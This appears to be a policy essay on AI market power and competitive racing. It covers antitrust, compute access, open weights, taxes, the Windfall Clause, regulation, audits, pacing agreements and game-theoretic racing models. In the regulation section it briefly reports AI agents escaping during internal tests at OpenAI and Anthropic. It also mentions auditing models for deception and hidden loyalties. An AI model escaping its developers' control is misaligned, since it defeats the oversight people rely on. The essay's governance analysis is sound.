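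The US government sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. His final order of September 2025 requires Google to share some search data with competitors and bans exclusive distribution deals for its search and AI products, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, and he allowed it to keep paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default.

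The order took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google still hadn't had to share any data. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that a technical committee had yet to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the criteria for who counts as a competitor. Google wants the appeals court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that they are succeeding without its help. The states that joined the case object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides have asked the court to hear them as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

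Google's strongest argument is that firms will invest less if they must share what they build with rivals. Mehta's order partly addresses this concern by requiring Google to share only certain data and search results, not its ranking methods. Delay is a more serious problem for using antitrust law against AI companies. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google, and it had hundreds of millions of users before any competitor received data.

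### Interoperability and fair access to computing power

Rules can also weaken a dominant company's hold without breaking up the company. Interoperability means one company's product works with another's, so customers can switch suppliers without starting again. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek recommended interoperability standards for the most capable models, and action to stop a monopoly over models from spreading to the products built on them. Cursor's users already benefit from something similar, because they can keep using OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

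A fair-access rule would require a company with scarce computers or a dominant model to serve competitors on the same terms as its own business, much as governments once made railways carry rivals' freight. Access now depends mostly on private contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $15 billion a year for computing power even though the two compete, and Google has a similar arrangement. SpaceX wants the revenue, but it could later decide to slow its rivals down instead. Anthropic itself restricted access for the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it, and cut off OpenAI two months later, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*.

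Equal prices would not guarantee equal access. Suppose a cloud company spends $3 an hour to run a chip and charges everyone $10, including its own AI division. A rival pays the full $10, but the division's payment stays inside the company, so its computing costs the company only $3. To remove that advantage, a regulator would have to cap the price or separate the two businesses, and a low cap would give the company less reason to build more data centres.

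A duty to supply models could also force a developer to serve a customer who copies or misuses them. The rule could allow a developer to refuse a customer for a proven breach of terms, and let an independent body decide what counts as proof. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to show that body that Cursor's new owner was likely to break its contract.

### Public computing

A government can also buy computers and let universities, small companies and public agencies use them. The United States has run a pilot programme for researchers since 2024. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for a few very large AI data centres. The fund would cover only about a year and a half of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. Much of the money would probably go to Nvidia, because public data centres need the same chips as private ones.

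Public programmes on this scale are unlikely to produce a rival to the leading developers, but they can support cheaper work that those developers have little reason to pay for. Academics could test a company's safety claims without asking the company for computing time. A hospital could run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to a commercial cloud. The officials who allocate the computers would gain some power, especially over researchers who criticise the government, so an independent body should decide who uses them.

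### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model. It can't raise the price of the published version or cut off a customer it dislikes. According to The Indian Express, supporters of the Hugging Face deal hope it will strengthen American open models against Chinese ones. Publication remains largely voluntary, and a company that publishes one model can withhold the next.

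With open weights, a small user no longer depends on the model's owner, but a large user still depends on the companies that supply computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so holding it takes eight chips with 141 gigabytes each. A university or medium-sized company can afford that. If those eight chips could serve 500 people at once, a country that wanted to serve 500,000 would need 8,000 chips, which it would probably have to buy from Nvidia or rent from a large cloud company.

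The main objection to publishing models is misuse. A company can cut off a customer who tries to make a weapon, but it can't recall a published model once thousands of people have copied it, and users can train that model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A shortage of chips does little to prevent this, because a criminal group can work with eight, far fewer than a country needs to serve everyone.

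Supporters of open release reply that many models add little to what a criminal could already do, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a published model. This is a good argument for weaker models, but it becomes less convincing as models become more capable. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a model only after testing it for the most dangerous abilities, or after a delay that gives people time to prepare defenses against misuse. A delay would also preserve some of the leading companies' power, since their customers would have to keep paying for the newest abilities.

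### Taxes and public wealth funds

The simplest way to share the income from AI is to tax it. Thomas Piketty proposed a progressive global tax on wealth in 2013, and the case for it would be much stronger in the automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe. In the earlier example of an automated economy, owners received 320 units and 100 workers received 0.8 each. A 25 per cent tax on the owners' income would raise 80 units, enough to double every worker's income.

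Critics say that taxing capital discourages investment. The size of that effect depends on how the tax is designed. In Albrecht's example, AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers require a 3 per cent return, so an untaxed machine has to earn 33 per cent. With a 25 per cent tax on what remains after the loss in value, it has to earn 34 per cent, because the tax takes 1 of the remaining 4 points. With a 25 per cent tax on everything the machine earns, it has to earn 44 per cent. A tax on each use of AI would work more like this second tax. It would be easy to collect from a few cloud companies, but it would also discourage useful work.

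Owners can avoid either tax by moving machines or profits abroad. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals to stop this. In 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main parts of the tax, and most of the leading AI companies outside China are American.

A public wealth fund would give people a share of the companies themselves. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that large American companies hand over 2.5 per cent of their value each year, in shares, to a fund for all adult citizens. After t years the original owners would hold a fraction

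0.975^t

of the company. That is about 78 per cent after ten years and half after about 27. Nothing like it exists in the United States, although the government did take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

Shares can carry votes as well as dividends, so a fund could also give people a say in companies' decisions. But if officials cast those votes, the fund moves power from company owners to the government, which would also have a financial reason to protect the companies' profits. Norway's fund partly avoids this problem by investing only abroad and limiting its stake in any company to about 10 per cent. A fund could also let citizens vote their own shares, though most small shareholders don't vote.

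### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The promise would be a legal commitment, and the amount would depend on the company's profit as a share of world output. The rates work like income tax brackets:

| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Portion the company gives away |
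|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit equals 2 per cent of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent of the next 0.9, and 20 per cent of the last 1:

0.009% + 0.2% = 0.209% of world output

With world output at $123.6 trillion, a company that earned a profit of about $2.5 trillion would give away about $258 billion, or about 10.5 per cent of that profit. A company that earned less than $124 billion would owe nothing.

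The proposal relies on companies signing before any of them knows whether it will earn a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 and put the present cost of its promise at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, though the 10 per cent discount rate they give yields about $1 billion. A large company could afford either sum. But if the firm's chance of success rose to 20 per cent, the cost would be twenty times as high, so companies will become less willing to sign as a windfall gets closer.

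No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, which the company removed in 2025, before the cap had redirected any enormous profits. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be harder to drop. O'Keefe and colleagues still worry that companies would use loopholes or accounting tricks to avoid paying, and admit that the clause alone can't solve this.

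Many people would prefer that elected governments tax the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax may be better overall, but argue that a clause needs the agreement of only a few companies and can send money to people in any country. An American tax would mostly benefit Americans, even if the AI had put people in Manila out of work. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way, and says that profits should be shared partly to avoid widening the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag. Under the clause, a company's directors would give away some of its money but keep control of everything else.

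### Collective bargaining over data

Journalists, scientists and artists produce much of the information that AI companies train on, but each has very little bargaining power alone. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a model, and would lose $10,000 if one of 1,000 writers withdrew her work but $40 million if they all did. Writers who negotiate separately can ask for at most $10,000 each, or $10 million in total, while all 1,000 negotiating together can ask for up to $40 million.

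*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people whose work supplies AI companies with information should pool that information and let trusted organisations negotiate for them. These organisations could demand payment, limits on how companies use the information, and reports on that use.

Vincent and colleagues base their case on the claim that AI rewards ever larger pools of capital under fewer decision-makers. Anyone can copy information almost for free, so competition drives its price towards zero. People have earned money from it mainly because the law protected it, they kept it secret, or others found it hard to understand. AI weakens the last of these barriers. For example, a few years ago perhaps three companies would have had chemists who could see the value of a new battery material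 described in a public paper. If AI lets everyone see it, the people who profit will be those with $2 billion to build a factory. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", and they expect that whoever won the contest for capital would have set safety aside along the way.

They offer no measurements to support this and acknowledge that past evidence on whether larger pools of capital earn more is mixed. Easy copying also hurts the leading AI companies. Musk admitted that xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, which must have cost far less than producing that knowledge from scratch. If rivals can keep doing this, a leader's capital gives it a shorter advantage than the argument assumes.

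Independent producers in the United States who bargain collectively risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on a price. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare such bargaining groups legal. So far creators have had more success in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, but the settlement gave them no say over future models.

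The strongest objection is that high fees could protect the largest developers, because small ones couldn't pay them. Vincent and colleagues suggest that data organisations could license some material freely to everyone except the market leaders. This would help newcomers, as long as the leaders couldn't get the same information elsewhere. A model trained on millions of old articles may not need most of the new ones, so groups that hold unpublished information, such as medical records or factory measurements, probably have the best prospects.

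### Money, decisions and borders

| Policy | What it mainly shares | Who benefits outside the companies' home country |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Decisions | Customers abroad, and foreign regulators can act too |
| Data sharing and fair access | Decisions | Foreign rivals, if the rules include them |
| Public computing | Decisions | Usually nobody |
| Open weights | Decisions | Anyone with suitable hardware |
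| Taxes | Money | People abroad only through treaties or aid |
| Public wealth fund | Money, and decisions if citizens vote the shares | Citizens of any country that buys shares |
| Windfall Clause | Money | Potentially everyone |
| Bargaining over data | Both | Members in any country |

Money is easier to share than control over decisions, because a company can pay a tax without changing anything it does. But a payment lasts only as long as someone with power wants it to continue. A citizen who lives on a dividend from AI profits can't go on strike if the government cuts it, so she has only her vote. Policies that share decisions give her some protection, provided that the alternatives are independent of each other. For example, five AI suppliers that all rent computers from the same cloud company offer much less choice than they seem to.

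People in countries without a leading AI company can't vote for the governments that tax and regulate those companies, so they depend most on policies that cross borders. Kenya's government could download an open-weight model today, but it would have to import chips to run it for millions of people. It could also buy shares in AI companies, which became easier in 2026 when SpaceX and Anthropic listed on the stock market, though a poor country can afford few of them. The Windfall Clause would cost Kenya nothing, but companies would have to sign it, and they owe Kenyans no duty and have little to fear from them.

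## Which policies would stop competition from rewarding the least scrupulous?

A developer that can win customers by skipping safety tests is tempted to skip them. A government can weaken that temptation by penalizing bad conduct, helping customers see it, or making competition between developers less intense. Giving citizens shares in AI companies wouldn't change what competition rewards, because the temptation is the same whoever receives the dividends.

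### Laws that bind every developer

In the earlier example, an inspector who caught every dry cleaner pouring solvent down the drain would have ended the advantage of doing it. A fine deters a company if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it is more than the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with sales of $40 billion a year could save $100 million by skipping tests. A fine of 3 per cent of sales, or $1.2 billion, would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 8 per cent. A fine of $1 million wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to pay.

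Those are roughly the maximum fines in Europe and California. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the models with the strictest duties | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
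| Companies with the fullest duties | Any size | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The two American laws mainly require a large developer to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Under California's law, a company may weaken its plan if it publishes the change and explains why. The law therefore punishes broken promises more than low standards, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be punished for breaking.

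The Commission's AI Office began to use its powers within a month. It asked some developers about safety and security, and asked more than 30 companies for missing summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both in December or January, though it publicly confirmed only that it had asked for information.

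Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the European law covers these incidents. The law exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research. If that argument fails, a developer could avoid much of the law by keeping its most dangerous models to itself. People who study AI-enabled coups also worry about developers doing this.

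Courts can deter bad conduct by making companies pay for the harm they do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition already makes developers prevent many kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one, but that they neglect rare catastrophes. Liability is also weakest against such catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $500 million. Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a reason to inspect the company, but no insurer could cover $20 trillion either. Fines and liability are therefore best suited to harms that a company could survive paying for, and rules for the worst harms have to apply before anything goes wrong.

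### Making conduct visible

Customers can reward a careful company only if they can tell it from a careless one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that divide a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions moves faster, but its customers may find out and leave. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, it gets two-thirds of the market against a careful rival instead of half. If we ignore the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, the team gains by skipping precautions only if customers have less than a one in four chance of finding out.

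Visibility helps less when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, as with the New York garages. A hospital would pay attention to an audit showing that an AI model invents test results, but a political campaign might welcome one showing that a model writes persuasive falsehoods.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, and each promised to monitor its models, form an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It contains no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find.

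Two months later the accord had produced mainly a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of the month, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to "aim" for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January.

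Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. She runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter requirements, but the problem is real. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has the same reason as a New York garage to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 473 factories, each of which normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the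 legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund. But a judgement about whether a model is deceptive is much harder to repeat than a chimney reading, and only a handful of groups can make such a judgement, so there would be few auditors to assign.

Under a mandatory system, regulators can also act when a company refuses to cooperate. The European AI Office can evaluate a model itself if it doesn't get enough information from the developer, a right the accord gives nobody.

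Publishing all test results would be a mistake. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that developers who see each other's results might behave less responsibly, and that detailed results could help people misuse a model. A developer could instead give auditors the details and tell the public only that a model has passed a certain threshold.

Even a perfect audit has little effect if the company won't stop when it gets a bad result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that much safety research, including tests for dangerous abilities, is far less useful to a developer under too much competitive pressure to hold back.

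### Agreements to slow down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a model for judging how much an agreement on speed could achieve. In the model, three developers decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's odds of winning a large commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

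A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over time, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 per cent. Developers who decided together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent, because they would all bear the whole risk and one of them would win the prize anyway. A month of delay therefore has to be 33 times as useful before a racing developer will accept it.

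| What the three developers do | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace they would choose together, and the others respond | Differs between developers | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

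One developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. Gan also concludes that the White House accord wouldn't slow the race, because it leaves each developer free to choose its speed. If audits made every developer use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the developers didn't respond to the extra safety by racing harder.

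These numbers are illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from another group's worked scenario. Gan assumed how fast developers race, then chose the strength of competition that would produce that speed. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the unlimited common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent.

Companies might sometimes slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose everything if either moves too far ahead of safety research. When the risk is low compared with the profits, both race. When it is high, they can't go on racing, and a firm in the lead will pause until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, they may race or pause, depending on what each expects of the other. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm could build a lead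 before its rival noticed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that poor monitoring can cause a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to stop first.

### Why competition law gets in the way

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal without considering its benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover it only partly. Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. Nine days after Amodei's essay appeared, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to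 AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that cheap bids lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request to Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson replied that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports a similar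 complaint from Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most of those who replied opposed an exemption but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

Opponents of an exemption are right that companies can already discuss safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company was doing so with Anthropic and Google without a waiver, and the official in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any developer with a concern. A 2014 policy statement also lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But companies would need protection for agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases, and Mondaq's *AI Safety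 Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover those.

A law that limited the pace would avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that refused to join a pact, and officials who answer to voters, rather than company executives, would choose the limit.

### Checking across borders

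A US limit on the pace of AI development would do little to reassure Americans if Chinese developers ignored it, and China's government would have the same worry about American developers. Fudenberg and Koh describe an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, that urges the US government to support an international effort to build the tools a slowdown would require.

Inspectors could start by using a register to track each advanced AI chip from the factory to a data centre, since a few companies make nearly all of them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. If 100,000 chips use 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 150 megawatts. That is enough to show up in a power company's records and to require cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

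Checking what chips are doing is harder than counting them. In Gan's model, and in real companies, developers can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to build the next AI model. Inspectors would need to see records of the work or visit in person, and governments would worry that the inspectors were stealing secrets. A cap on the total number of chips would be much easier to check than a limit on the share used for research, though it would leave less computing power for harmless uses.

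Checking also gets harder over time, as China makes more of its own chips and developers learn to do more with fewer of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the spread of powerful AI increases the number of groups that would have to join a pause. Publishing a model's weights makes users less dependent on its maker but can add to this problem.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors affects the danger. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts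 every team equally.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad to them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

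s = µ / (en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. If µ is at least as large as en, teams take every precaution. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Each of five teams has less chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more knowledge makes things worse. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when e = 1.

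| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 3, two teams | µ = 3, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 30% | 54% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader may cut its safety margin if it sees a rival close behind. When µ is larger, ability matters more than risk-taking and everyone is safer. Adding teams can then reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

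Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information, because the firms in their model can respond to what they see. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so knowing about a rival can only help them decide how much to risk. If firms can slow down when a rival does, observing each other makes restraint possible. AI companies release systems repeatedly and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's later model probably fits them better. Their result supports letting rivals verify that a company has paused, which doesn't require telling them how its newest system works.

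In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reducing enmity is the most effective change that policy could plausibly make. For two teams with µ = 1 and no information, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50 per cent to zero. Sharing the winner's profits would reduce enmity because losing would then be less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model in a proposal for such sharing.

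### One project or several?

If fewer teams are safer, a single team would seem to be safest. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing developers, from 53 per cent for two to 75 for three and 81 for four. A government could merge its country's developers into one national project, or several governments could run an international one. A single project could spend as long as it needed on each test, and inspectors would have only one place to visit.

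A national project would still have foreign rivals. Suppose five companies have an enmity of 0.3, because their owners want to win but could live with losing. With µ = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If two governments merge the companies into two rival national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 50 per cent, despite there being fewer teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind an enemy, and that a race between states would probably increase secrecy. Merging companies makes sense as a safety measure only if the governments also reach some understanding with each other.

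An international project would remove the foreign rival, but whoever ran it would control the most powerful AI in the world, with no competitor for its critics to turn to. The audits and divided control that Forethought recommends against coups would matter most there, and the project's leaders would be well placed to weaken them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a joint project limited to safety research and warns that even there, members could copy the models they studied. Restricting membership would reduce that danger but leave more countries without a say.

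A common rule could provide much of the safety without a merger. In Gan's model, the fall from 75 per cent to 6 happens while all three developers remain in business. Somebody has to enforce the rule, but that takes narrower powers than running the project. An agency that could halt a training run but had no right to use the model would be much less useful to someone who wanted to seize power.

Officials could abuse even this limited power. The Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor after a contract dispute, and an official who could stop training runs could threaten a critic's company in the same way. It would help to publish the criteria, allow a quick appeal to a court, and require two independent bodies to agree before either could halt a company's work for long.

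### Do rules protect the companies that already lead?

Ferguson's suspicion has some support from other industries. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American cement after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The new rules made opening a plant considerably more expensive, and the weaker competition that followed hurt customers and benefited established producers.

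Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found a similar effect from Europe's data protection law, the GDPR. They tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15 per cent. The websites mostly dropped small suppliers, which raised concentration among suppliers by 17 per cent. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but an effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

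AI rules could work in the same way, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A $20 million audit takes 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $40 billion, but 20 per cent at one with sales of $100 million. California and New York deal with this by reserving their fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. However, a company below that threshold could still build a dangerous model, especially by copying a larger company's. Public money for small developers' audits would close that gap without shutting those companies out of the market.

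A speed limit could protect the leading companies more than any paperwork would, because their rivals would take longer to catch up. A ceiling on capability would let rivals catch up, much as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because companies that reached it would have to wait until safety research justified raising it. Leading companies would therefore have good reason to prefer the speed limit, so their response to a proposed ceiling would be a useful test of whether they want safety or protection from competitors.

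### What reduces both dangers

A ceiling that applied to both companies and governments would ease the race and prevent anyone from getting far ahead. Fines that grow with a company's sales would also help with both dangers. So would auditors whom developers neither choose nor pay, provided they looked for hidden loyalties as well as accidents. None of these measures requires the public to trust one company or official with the most capable models.

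An antitrust exemption that let companies set their own pace would ease the race by giving the leading companies more control over the industry. A national project would ease it by giving a government more control, but might worsen the race with other countries. Publishing the most capable models would spread power but intensify the race by adding competitors who never agreed to any limit. Gan found that open publication could eliminate the race, but only if every developer published every discovery at once, because a company that kept one good idea to itself would regain a head start.
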